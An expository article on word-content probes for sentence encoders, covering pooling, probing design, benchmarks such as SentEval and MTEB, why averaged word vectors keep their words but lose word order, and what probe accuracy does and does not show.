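# What word-content probes reveal about sentence encoders, and why a high score need not mean good sentence meaning

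## Sentence encoders, probes and tests of sentence meaning

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a sentence embedding. Search engines, duplicate detectors and text classifiers often use embeddings instead of the text, so their quality depends on what information about the sentence the embedding keeps. Researchers can examine part of this information with a word-content probe, a small classifier trained to predict, from the embedding alone, which words the sentence contained.

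Knowing which words a sentence contains is not enough to know what it means, though. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. An encoder could therefore score perfectly on word content and still be unable to tell these two sentences apart. To judge how far a good word-content score is evidence that an encoder represents sentence meaning well, we need to know how encoders build embeddings, how probes extract information from them, and what researchers accept as a test of meaning.

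### From text to embedding

An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives each token a vector, a list of typically several hundred or several thousand numbers (its coordinates). A sentence of five tokens now has five vectors and a sentence of thirty has thirty, so a last step, pooling, combines them into a single vector whose length no longer depends on the sentence. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, write the whole process as a function:

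$$ENC: \{w_1, w_2, \dots, w_N\} \mapsto \mathbf{s} \in \mathbb{R}^k$$

Here $N$, the number of words, varies from sentence to sentence, and $k$, the number of coordinates in the embedding $\mathbf{s}$, stays the same.

The token vectors may be fixed or may depend on context. Word2vec and GloVe, two methods from the early 2010s, learn one vector for each word, so "bank" has the same vector beside "river" as beside "loan". Most newer encoders use transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT, which Google released in 2018, and today's large language models. Transformers bring in context through self-attention, as Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) explain in *MTEB*. Each token's vector takes in a weighted mixture of other tokens' vectors, so BERT's vector for "dog" can differ depending on whether the dog bites or is bitten.

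Pooling also takes several forms. Mean pooling averages the token vectors, and *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher, 2026) still describes this as the standard way to get a sentence vector. Max pooling keeps the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens. *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) uses max pooling for some of its encoders, and for others takes only the final vector from a network that reads the sentence word by word.

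BERT allows a further option because it places a special classification token, usually written CLS, before the first word. This token does not represent any word in the sentence, but self-attention lets its vector gather information from all the other tokens, so an encoder can use that vector alone as the embedding. GPT models process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole sentence. Some encoders built on these models use that vector, and others compute a weighted average of the token vectors.

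Pooling word vectors can lose word order. If we leave out "the" and give "dog" the fixed vector (4, 1), "bit" (1, 5) and "man" (1, 3), then "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" both have a mean of (2, 3) and a maximum of (4, 5), because neither operation depends on the order of its inputs. A sentence embedding made by averaging fixed word vectors, called a bag of vectors, is therefore the same for both sentences whatever values the vectors have. If the vectors depend on context, they can change when the words swap places, so the two embeddings can differ. Whether they differ enough to matter has to be tested for each encoder.

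The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\| \, \|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For a bag of vectors, the cosine between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" is exactly 1, the same as between a sentence and itself.

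### How a probe works

An embedding's coordinates have no labels, so nobody can tell just by looking at them that a sentence is in the past tense. Probing is an indirect way to find out whether the embedding encodes tense. The tense task from Conneau and colleagues is one example. They credit the general approach to Shi and colleagues (2016) and to Adi and colleagues.

The experimenter freezes a trained encoder so that its parameters cannot change, then uses it to embed a large set of sentences whose main-verb tense is known. The experimenter trains a separate classifier to predict the tense labels from the embeddings, without showing it the sentences, and measures its accuracy on embeddings of sentences that were not used in training. If the encoder were not frozen, it could start to store tense during the experiment, and the accuracy would then describe an altered encoder.

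Much of the work in designing probes goes into removing shortcuts. Conneau and colleagues drew sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books. For each probe, they used 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing. They balanced the classes so that a classifier would gain nothing by always guessing the most common label. In the tense task, they also made sure that no verb form was the target in both training and test sentences, so memorising that "walked" is past tense would not help a classifier on the test.

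The choice of classifier affects what a probe can find. Logistic regression, the simplest common choice, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A property is linearly readable if such a weighted sum can recover it. A small neural network with a hidden layer can also recover properties that depend on more complicated combinations of coordinates. Conneau and colleagues wanted large training sets partly because a classifier with many parameters needs many examples.

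Adi and colleagues state the premise of probing this way: if nobody can train a classifier to predict a property from an embedding, then the embedding does not contain that property, or at least not in a form that is useful given how people are likely to use the embedding. This premise covers only failure, and interpreting a classifier's success requires a separate argument because it may succeed for more than one reason.

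### Tests of sentence meaning

Researchers have no direct measure of sentence meaning, so they choose tasks on which a good representation of meaning should help. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) collects many of the standard ones.

The most common test of sentence meaning is semantic textual similarity (STS). People rate pairs of sentences from 0 to 5 for similarity in meaning, and the tester compares these ratings with the cosine similarities of the embeddings. In one pair, rated 4.6, the first sentence reports that an ammonia leak killed 15 people in Shanghai and the second that it killed at least 15. Agreement is usually given as a Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of the pairs by cosine with their ranking by human rating. It is 1 when the two rankings match exactly, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. An encoder can therefore do well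 on STS even if all its cosines are far too high, as long as it ranks the pairs correctly.

Semantic relatedness is a looser notion, since sentences about the same subject can be closely related without making the same claim. In the SICK dataset, a sentence about a man singing and playing the guitar and one about a man opening a package of headphones score 1.6 on a similar scale. In entailment tests, a classifier must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Paraphrase detection means deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. Its best-known English dataset has about 5,700 pairs from news sources on the web, with human judgements. In retrieval, the encoder embeds a query and a collection of documents, and a good encoder gives the relevant documents the highest similarity to the query.

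An encoder can do well on one of these abilities and poorly on another, even for the same pair of sentences. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are closely related, but they are not paraphrases and neither entails the other. Only one of them is relevant to someone searching for reports of dog attacks. A high cosine for the pair would be right as a measure of relatedness but wrong as a sign of paraphrase.

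Success on any one task is also not the same as representing meaning. Lai and Hockenmaier (2014), cited by Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, got good accuracy on the SICK entailment task largely by checking for explicit negation words. One contradiction in SICK pairs "A man is sitting on a chair and rubbing his eyes" with a sentence that begins "There is no man". A classifier could get this right by detecting the word "no", which is part of the sentence's word content. The problem extends well beyond sentence encoders. *SHELF* (2026) cites warnings by Raji and colleagues about benchmarks that claim to measure broad constructs, and a review of 445 benchmarks in which Bean and colleagues found recurring weaknesses of this sort.

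The tests also differ in how they use the embeddings, as Conneau and Kiela point out. STS takes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, with no learned weights. The SICK relatedness, entailment and paraphrase tasks train a classifier on top of the embeddings. For entailment, the classifier receives both embeddings, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, the absolute differences of their coordinates, $|\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v}|$, and the products of their coordinates, $\mathbf{u} * \mathbf{v}$. Training lets it weight a few useful coordinates heavily and ignore the others. In this respect a probe is much closer to an entailment test than to STS.

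### SentEval and MTEB

SentEval is the toolkit that Conneau and Kiela built so that researchers could run such tests in the same way. Until then each group had used its own pipeline, and on small datasets a minor difference in set-up could change the outcome. The user supplies a function that turns sentences into embeddings, and the toolkit does the rest. Besides the tasks on sentence pairs, it includes classification of single sentences, for instance by the sentiment of a film review or the type of a question. The SentEval code library now has 17 such application tasks, along with the ten probing tasks of Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues:

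| Probing task | What the classifier predicts | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | The range in which the number of words falls | 6 |
| Word content | Which word from a fixed list the sentence contains | 1,000 |
| Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 2 |
| Tree depth | How many levels the grammatical tree has | 8 |
| Top constituents | The sequence of phrases at the top of the tree | 20 |
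| Tense | The tense of the main verb | 2 |
| Subject number | Whether the main subject is singular or plural | 2 |
| Object number | Whether the direct object is singular or plural | 2 |
| Semantic odd man out | Whether another word has replaced a noun or verb | 2 |
| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | 2 |

Conneau and colleagues class sentence length and word content as surface tasks, because anyone can solve them by looking at the tokens, without knowing the language. They call the tasks from tense onwards semantic, though they admit that the boundary between syntax and semantics is somewhat arbitrary. Even these semantic tasks are narrow, since knowing that the subject is singular and the verb is in the past tense doesn't tell you whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog.

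MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, is broader and more current. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced it because researchers were judging encoders on a few kinds of task, often STS alone, which left it unclear how well they would do at search or clustering. The original version had 58 datasets covering eight types of task: classification, clustering, pair classification, reranking, retrieval, STS, scoring summaries, and matching translations across languages. It had no category for probing, but its classification tasks use the same method as a probe, training a logistic regression on the embeddings and scoring it on a test set.

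*MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) has since expanded the benchmark to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages and added a second English version of 41 tasks, which runs much faster than the first. The new English version leaves out some popular datasets, such as MS MARCO, because developers often train on them and scores would partly reflect that training. In October 2025 the maintainers released version 2 of the software, which MTEB (2025) presents as a redesign with better support for images and for retrieval systems that do not use embeddings. InfoQ (2025) reported in the same month that the public leaderboard had gained a retrieval section with a new benchmark, RTEB. MTEB's documentation now lists more than 1,000 tasks and more than 1,000 languages, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls it the de facto reference leaderboard for text embeddings. With so many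 versions, an "MTEB score" means little unless the reader knows which benchmark and which tasks it averages.

According to MTEB's *Overview*, classification tests whether embeddings are "linearly separable by category", and semantic similarity tests whether cosine similarity reflects human judgements. An encoder may have one property without the other, but a single average combines the two.

In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) raise a different objection to the single score, arguing that it hides how encoders respond to different kinds of variation in the text. Their benchmark uses a language model to paraphrase, lengthen, shorten or translate the test sentences during evaluation. Human raters checked samples of the rewritten texts to see whether they kept the original meaning. This kind of test changes the words while keeping the meaning roughly constant,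 whereas the dog and man example requires a test that keeps the words and changes the meaning.

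## How a word-content probe works, and why averaged word vectors pass it

Averaging word vectors gives the same result for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", yet a simple classifier can usually identify from that average which words the sentence contained. On SentEval's word-content task, averaged word vectors score 91.6%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This is possible because of the geometry of vectors with hundreds of coordinates.

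Word-content probes have two main designs. In one, the classifier receives a sentence embedding and a candidate word, and predicts whether the sentence contains that word. In the other, it receives only the embedding and predicts which word from a fixed list the sentence contains.

### Did this word occur?

Adi and colleagues built the yes-or-no version from 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, using 150,000 for training and 25,000 each for development and testing. Each example joins a sentence embedding end to end with the vector of one word, and the classifier predicts whether the word occurred in the sentence. Each sentence gave them two examples, one with a word it contains and one with a word it doesn't, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

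When Adi and colleagues drew negative words (those that did not occur in the sentence) at random from the whole corpus, classifiers tended to memorise which words were usually right answers, without relating them to the sentence. They therefore drew each negative word from the words that were positive examples for some other sentence. A word such as "dog" could then be the right answer for one sentence and the wrong answer for another, so the word alone was not enough to determine the answer.

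This design needs a classifier with a hidden layer. With only a weighted sum, the score for sentence embedding $\mathbf{s}$ and word vector $\mathbf{w}$ would be

$$\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b} \cdot \mathbf{w} + c$$

where $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $c$ are learned. Suppose "dog" scores higher than "loan" for one sentence. The sentence contributes the same amount to both scores, so "dog" will also score higher for every other sentence, including sentences about loans. To relate the word to the sentence, the classifier has to combine their coordinates in a more complicated way. Adi and colleagues used one hidden layer, as wide as the input, after trying networks with up to three layers. A high score in this design is therefore not evidence that word content is linearly readable.

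Adi and colleagues also took the test sentences from the text on which they had trained the encoders. They did this to test each encoder on what were presumably its best embeddings, but the scores may be somewhat inflated as a result.

### Which of 1,000 words?

In the yes-or-no design, the result also depends on the quality of the added word vector, so Conneau and colleagues designed a task that uses only the sentence embedding. They ranked the words of their book corpus by frequency and took the 1,000 words between ranks 2,000 and 3,000. For each word, they collected the same number of sentences, each containing that word and no other from the list. The classifier predicts from the embedding which of the 1,000 words the sentence contains.

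With 100,000 training sentences, the probe is trained on 100 examples of each word and tested on ten more. Random guessing gets 0.1% accuracy. (The published table lists 0.5% for always choosing the most common class, which is not possible with 1,000 classes of equal size.) A classifier given only the sentence's length gets 0.2%.

For most of their probing tasks, Conneau and colleagues report results from a small neural network. For word content they report logistic regression, which consistently did better. With more than two classes, logistic regression uses the softmax formula:

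$$P(\text{word } j \mid \mathbf{s}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{a}_j \cdot \mathbf{s} + b_j)}{\sum_{m=1}^{1000} \exp(\mathbf{a}_m \cdot \mathbf{s} + b_m)}$$

Each word $j$ on the list has its own learned weights $\mathbf{a}_j$, one for each coordinate of the embedding, and a learned constant $b_j$. The weighted sum in the numerator is the word's score. Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the 1,000 probabilities add up to 1. The classifier predicts the word with the highest score. For an embedding with 300 coordinates, it learns 300,000 weights and 1,000 constants. Because each score is a weighted sum, success here means that the word is linearly readable.

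The choice of classifier can greatly affect the score. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska (2019), in *Empirical Linguistic Study of Sentence Embeddings*, ran a similar task in English and Polish with 750 words, again with 100 training sentences per word. Their classifier was a neural network with 50 hidden units. Averages of fastText vectors, a type of fixed word vector, scored 46.7% in English and 45.8% in Polish, about half of what Conneau and colleagues found for averaged fastText vectors. A network with 50 hidden units is severely restricted, because it must compress the embedding into 50 numbers before choosing among 750 words. The corpora and the versions of the vectors also differed, so the classifier may not explain the whole gap. Word-content scores from different set-ups are not comparable, even when the tasks have the same name.

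The 1,000-word design also leaves a lot of word content untested:

- **Common words.** The list starts at rank 2,000, so it leaves out words such as "not", "no" and "if", which can reverse or qualify a whole sentence.
- **Rare words.** Most names and technical terms fall below rank 3,000.
- **Word sense.** If "bank" were on the list, its label would be the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.
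- **Repetition.** The label identifies a word but does not say how many times it occurs.
- **Who did what.** If "bit" were on the list, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would both have the label "bit".

The classifier also has to identify only one word per sentence. An encoder could lose the other eleven words of a twelve-word sentence and still get a perfect score. The yes-or-no design covers more of the vocabulary because Adi and colleagues pick the positive word at random from the whole sentence, but it does not test sense, repetition or roles either.

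### Why an average keeps its words

When twelve word vectors with hundreds of coordinates are averaged, each one usually remains recognizable in the result, because two randomly chosen directions in such a space are almost always close to perpendicular. If the vectors had only two or three coordinates, averaging would make them unrecognizable.

To see how this helps, take a sentence of $n$ different words whose vectors $\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_n$ have length 1 and point in random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions. The embedding is their average, $\mathbf{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{v}_i$. To check whether some word with vector $\mathbf{u}$ is in the sentence, take its dot product with the embedding, the sum of products in the numerator of the cosine formula:

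$$\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{u} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}$$

If the word is present, one term in the sum is the dot product of $\mathbf{u}$ with itself, which is 1. After division by $n$, the word contributes a signal of $1/n$ to the result.

The other terms are dot products between different words. For random directions these average zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of a sum of $n$ of them is $\sqrt{n/d}$, not $n/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by $n$ gives the noise:

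$$\text{noise} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}, \qquad \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

For a twelve-word sentence and vectors with 300 coordinates, dot products are around 1/12, or 0.083, for words in the sentence and around 0 for words outside it, with a standard deviation of about 0.017. The gap is therefore five standard deviations, and a cut-off halfway across it would misclassify only about 0.6% of words.

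Picking one word out of 1,000 is harder, because the right word has to score higher than all 999 wrong ones. The wrong words' scores are noise, and the highest of them is usually a little over three standard deviations above zero. The right word's score averages five standard deviations above zero, so it is the highest about 96% of the time. In a sentence of 28 words, the longest that Conneau and colleagues used, the right word's score averages only 3.3 standard deviations and is the highest about half the time. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio for several sentence lengths and embedding sizes.

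| Words in the sentence | 100 coordinates | 300 coordinates | 768 coordinates | 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12.4 | 28.6 |
| 12 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 18.5 |
| 28 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 12.1 |

Logistic regression can carry out this test. If the weights $\mathbf{a}_j$ for each word are a multiple of that word's vector, the word's score is a multiple of the dot product above. The classifier isn't given the word vectors, so it has to learn suitable weights from its 100 examples per word, but it can also learn weights that work better than these multiples.

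The argument also applies outside language. *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018) uses it to test whether an item belongs to a set of $k$ random vectors. Comparing the item with each member in turn takes $k/2$ dot products on average, but one dot product with the sum of the members gives the answer with high probability. Hyperdimensional computing, which represents data as very long vectors, relies on the same effect. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) describes recovery as distinguishing two normal distributions of similarity values, "hit" for the correct item and "reject" for all the others.

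Measurements fit the formula well. *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) reports how many random vectors one can add before members and non-members of the sum become hard to distinguish. Its conservative limits are 25 vectors at 256 dimensions, 50 at 512 and 100 at 1,024. In all three cases $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 3.2. With more than 80 vectors at 256 dimensions, where the ratio drops below 1.8, members and non-members were almost indistinguishable.

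### Sentence length and embedding size

According to the formula, word content should be harder to read from longer sentences and easier to read from larger embeddings. Adi and colleagues confirmed the effect of length, finding that accuracy fell roughly linearly with sentence length for every encoder they tested.

Adi and colleagues tried embedding sizes from 100 to 1,000 coordinates, and averaged word vectors did best at 300 and much worse above that. They do not explain the drop. One possible reason is that their classifier had to learn how to compare the vectors, whereas the formula assumes a direct comparison with the right word vector. The classifier's hidden layer has 360,000 weights at 300 coordinates per vector and 4 million at 1,000, with no more sentences to learn from. More information in the embedding does not guarantee a higher probe score if the classifier becomes harder to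 train.

Adi and colleagues were surprised to find that averages also encode sentence length. A classifier could sort them into eight length ranges with 45% to 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common range. Replacing every word with a random one barely reduced the accuracy, so the classifier was not relying on words that are typical of long sentences. The same cancellation that keeps the noise low explains the result, because averaging more vectors cancels more of their length. The average of $n$ random vectors of length 1 has a length of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.45 for five words, 0.29 for twelve and 0.19 for 28.

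### Real word vectors

Real word vectors do not point in random directions, because the methods that produce them give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. As a result, "puppy" will have a fairly high dot product with the average for "the dog bit the man" even though the word is not in the sentence. In practice, this weakens the argument much less than one would expect.

Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018), in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, write the sum of a text's word vectors as

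$$\mathbf{z} = A\mathbf{x}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ lists how many times each word in the vocabulary occurs in the text, and the columns of $A$ are the word vectors. Recovering the words means working backwards from $\mathbf{z}$ to $\mathbf{x}$. If the vocabulary has 50,000 words and the vectors have 300 coordinates, that means solving 300 equations with 50,000 unknowns, which normally have infinitely many solutions. But a sentence uses only a handful of the 50,000 words, so almost all the entries of $\mathbf{x}$ are zero. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, provides methods for finding solutions of this kind.

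The standard guarantees for these methods require the columns of $A$ to be nearly perpendicular. Arora and colleagues point out that real word vectors cannot meet this condition, yet they found that these vectors preserved the words of film reviews more efficiently than random vectors did. They sketch a possible explanation but leave a rigorous one to later work.

How many words one can recover depends heavily on the method. White, Togneri and colleagues (2016) made an early attempt in *Generating Bags of Words from the Sums of their Word Embeddings*, using a greedy algorithm that builds the bag of words step by step. They also proved that finding the best set of words is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

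Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018), in *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*, compared three methods of recovering words from the average of their 300-dimensional vectors, using a dictionary of 100,000 words. Looking up the words nearest to the average recovered only two. A standard method for finding solutions with few non-zero entries recovered five, and a more thorough search of the same type recovered 36. With a dictionary of more than 500,000 words, they could recover over 90 words if the words had similar meanings, but only around 20 if the words were chosen at random.

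In *Capturing Word Order in Averaging Based Sentence Embeddings*, Lee, Camacho Collados and colleagues (2020) achieved the best result for ordinary sentences. Using 300-dimensional fastText vectors, they recovered exactly the right words for 99.8% of their test sentences, which had up to 25 words.

These methods have access to the word vectors and solve an optimisation problem for each sentence, while the probe in the 1,000-word task has only its learned weights. But the probe's task is much easier, since it has to find one word from a list of 1,000, while these methods have to find every word in the sentence from an entire dictionary. Training can also help the probe distinguish similar words. If "dog" and "puppy" were both on the list, training could give more weight to the coordinates on which they differ.

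### What an average loses

The words in an average are recoverable, but their order is not. As with the dog and the man, any reordering $\pi$ of the positions 1 to $n$ gives the same average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{v}_{\pi(i)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{v}_i$$

A probe receives only the averaged embedding, which is the same for every ordering of the same words, so it must give the same answer for all of them. If the correct answers for two orderings differ, the probe will get at least one wrong. A larger probe or more training data would not help.

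The probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues show the contrast clearly. The table gives the percentage accuracy for two baselines that ignore word order and for humans.

| Representation | Word content | Swapped neighbouring words | Out-of-place word | Swapped clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (tf-idf) | 97.8 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 50.5 |
| Bag of fastText vectors | 91.6 | 50.8 | 54.2 | 54.8 |
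| Human estimate | 100 | 98.0 | 81.2 | 85.0 |
| Chance | 0.1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The tf-idf baseline counts the words and gives more weight to those that occur in few sentences. It has one number for every word in the vocabulary, so its 97.8% on word content is unsurprising. The bag of vectors compresses the same information into 300 numbers and scores only about six points lower.

Swapping two neighbouring words leaves the average unchanged, and the bag of vectors scores 50.8%, which is chance. Swapping two clauses also leaves the average unchanged, but the score is 54.8%. With 10,000 test sentences, sampling error is about half a percentage point, so luck is unlikely to explain this. Since a bag of vectors depends only on the words, the intact and altered sentences in this dataset must differ slightly in which words they contain.

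The out-of-place word task is different because replacing a noun or verb does change the average. In one altered sentence, "a spoonful" replaces "a ploy". A probe could in principle succeed by learning which words tend to occur together, but it barely does, scoring 54.2%. The task is difficult because identifying the words in a sentence is not enough to tell whether they fit together.

Averages do much better on some tasks that seem to require grammar. The bag of vectors scores 89.1% on the tense of the main verb, 82.1% on whether the subject is singular or plural, and 79.8% on the same question for the object. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in ordinary language. In 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb has the same tense as most of the verbs in the sentence. Word vectors carry information about tense, so their average reflects the majority tense, and a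 probe can get the right answer without identifying the main verb.

Word order can be partly predicted from the words alone. In another task, Adi and colleagues gave a classifier the sentence embedding and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and had it predict which word came first. With averaged word vectors as the sentence embedding, the classifier reached 70% accuracy, although averages contain no information about order. When they gave it only the two word vectors, accuracy dropped by only about three points. The classifier had mostly learned general facts about English, such as which words tend to come early in a sentence.

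Shuffling the words of each sentence confirmed this. Accuracy on word order fell to chance, while accuracy on word content and length stayed the same because shuffling does not change the averages. By contrast, an LSTM (a network that processes a sentence one word at a time) trained to reproduce its input did nearly as well on shuffled sentences as on normal ones. With 1,000 coordinates per embedding, it got the order right 91% of the time on normal sentences, so the embeddings contained information about word order.

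Adding word order to an average is not difficult. Lee and colleagues did so by attaching two more averages, one of vectors for pairs of neighbouring words and one of vectors for triples. "The dog bit the man" contains the pair "dog bit" and "the man bit the dog" contains "man bit", so the two sentences now have different embeddings. From these longer embeddings, Lee and colleagues could reconstruct 97.9% of test sentences exactly, including word order. But they also note, citing Arora and colleagues, that adding such averages does not clearly improve results on tasks such as sentence similarity, so an embedding that retains enough to reconstruct a sentence need not represent its meaning better.

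### What untrained encoders keep

Averaging is a fixed operation that involves no learning beyond the word vectors themselves. Conneau and colleagues also tested more complicated encoders without training them, leaving their weights at random starting values. The input was still pre-trained fastText vectors, so these encoders had informative word vectors to work with but had learned nothing about how to combine them. Their word-content scores differ enormously:

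| Untrained encoder | Word content | Sentence length | Swapped neighbouring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, max pooling | 88.8 | 73.3 | 70.6 |
| BiLSTM, last state | 43.8 | 36.7 | 49.8 |
| Gated convolutional network, max pooling | 17.1 | 90.3 | 62.0 |

The first two encoders differ only in pooling. A BiLSTM is two LSTMs, one processing the sentence from left to right and the other from right to left. At each word, an LSTM updates a list of numbers called its state. Gates, with values between 0 and 1, control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new word to add. With small random weights, the gates tend to stay near one half. If the network keeps half of its old state at each step, a word's contribution shrinks to about a thousandth after ten more words. The most recent words then dominate the last state, which probably explains much of the low score.

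Arora and colleagues show that an LSTM with suitable weights can avoid losing words this way by keeping its old state in full and adding each new word vector to it. Its last state is then exactly the sum of the word vectors. Random weights do not produce this behavior.

Max pooling avoids the problem by using the states at every position, so an early word can affect the embedding through the state just after the network has processed it. With 1,024 coordinates and twelve words, each position supplies about 85 coordinates on average. This change raises the word-content score by 45 points without any training.

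The convolutional network also uses max pooling but has the lowest word-content score of the three. It first adds information about each word's position. Each of its eight layers then combines the vectors of neighbouring words, three positions at a time, so a single vector in the last layer can depend on 17 words. After eight rounds of random mixing, the same word probably leaves a different pattern in the embedding depending on its position and neighbours, so no fixed set of logistic regression weights will pick it out. The embedding still contains information about the sentence, since a probe can predict sentence length from it with 90.3% accuracy. A low word-content score may only mean that the words are in a form that the probe cannot decode.

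Mean pooling sometimes preserves word content better than max pooling. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska applied both to the same token vectors. For fastText in English, mean pooling scored 46.7% on word content and max pooling scored 24.4%. For BERT, the scores were 45.5% and 35.2%. Mean pooling also scored higher in Polish. Every word contributes to every coordinate of an average, while max pooling keeps only the largest value in each coordinate. Max pooling helps the untrained BiLSTM because the alternative there is to keep only the last state.

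The untrained BiLSTM with max pooling also scored 73.3% on the out-of-place word task, which is harder to explain. Conneau and colleagues suggest that multiplying by random weights at each step gives the network a rough record of word positions. That could help it notice swapped words but, as they point out, it should not help it notice an unsuitable word. The network labelled 83% of a sample of sentences as altered, when only about half were, and they saw no clear reason for its errors.

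Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, did not get the high score that Conneau and colleagues found. Their random LSTM scored 49.7% on the out-of-place word task and 55.2% on swapped neighbours. They warn that small choices in pooling and padding (the blank symbols that bring sentences in a batch to the same length) can accidentally favour some methods. The earlier high score may come from such a detail rather than from the architecture.

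Wieting and Kiela also tested a much simpler random encoder. It multiplies each word vector by a random matrix, expanding it from 300 to 4,096 coordinates, and then pools the results. On word content, this raised the score from 87.5% for an ordinary bag of vectors to 97.1%. The expansion alone cannot make new information linearly readable. If $W$ is the random matrix and the encoder simply averages, then any weighted sum of the new coordinates is also a weighted sum of the old ones:

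$$\mathbf{a} \cdot (W\mathbf{s}) = (W^{\top}\mathbf{a}) \cdot \mathbf{s}$$

The improvement must therefore come from something else. Wieting and Kiela also allowed max pooling and a step that sets negative values to zero, and either could make a difference. The larger embedding may also make the classifier easier to train. This random encoder had the highest word-content score in their comparison, ahead of two trained encoders, and it scored 49.8% on detecting swapped words.

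## What a probe's accuracy shows, and what it does not

Wieting and Kiela's random encoder scored 97.1% on word content without learning anything about sentences. Such a score bears differently on three claims. The first is that the words are *present* in the embedding, so that someone with unlimited data and computing power could work them out. The second is that they are *readable*, so that a simple classifier can learn to extract them from a limited number of examples. The third is that they are *used*, either by the encoder's own training task or by a later system that takes the embedding as input.

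A probe's accuracy directly measures only how well a classifier can read word content from a sentence embedding. A high score also implies that the embedding contains this information, because a classifier cannot reliably extract what is missing. A low score does not imply that the information is absent, and no score is evidence that it is used.

### Almost any encoder keeps the words

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that presence is hardly worth testing. They measure what a representation holds about a property by their mutual information. For a word-content probe, with $T$ as the word to predict and $E$ as the embedding, this is

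$$I(T;E) = H(T) - H(T \mid E)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the average number of bits needed to state the answer, and $H(T \mid E)$ is the average number still needed once the embedding is known. With 1,000 equally common words, $H(T)$ is $\log_2 1000$, or about 9.97 bits.

The encoder computes $E$ from the sentence $S$ and nothing else. According to the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, such a computation cannot add information about $T$:

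$$I(T;E) \le I(T;S)$$

The embedding therefore cannot hold more information about the words than the sentence does. If the encoder never gives two sentences the same embedding, someone could in principle look up the sentence from its embedding, so the embedding holds all 9.97 bits.

Pimentel and colleagues prove this for BERT's token vectors and grammatical labels, but the same reasoning applies to sentence embeddings. They consider the uniqueness assumption mild because there are so many more possible vectors than sentences that an exact match has essentially no chance of occurring. They ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which seems safe here. An embedding with 300 coordinates of 32 bits each can hold 9,600 bits, and naming twelve words from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes only about 187. Averages of fixed word vectors violate the assumption, since all orderings of the same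 words share one embedding. But those orderings also share the same word content, so the average can still hold all of that content.

If nearly every encoder holds the full 9.97 bits, differences in word-content scores cannot be differences in presence. They reflect how easily a particular classifier extracts the words. Accuracy does guarantee a minimum amount of information. By Fano's inequality, another standard result, a probe with $K$ equally common classes and error rate $p$ implies

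$$I(T;E) \ge \log_2 K - h(p) - p \log_2 (K-1)$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The 91.6% that averaged fastText vectors score guarantees at least 8.7 bits. A score of 17.5% guarantees only 1.1 bits, but the true amount could still be 9.97.

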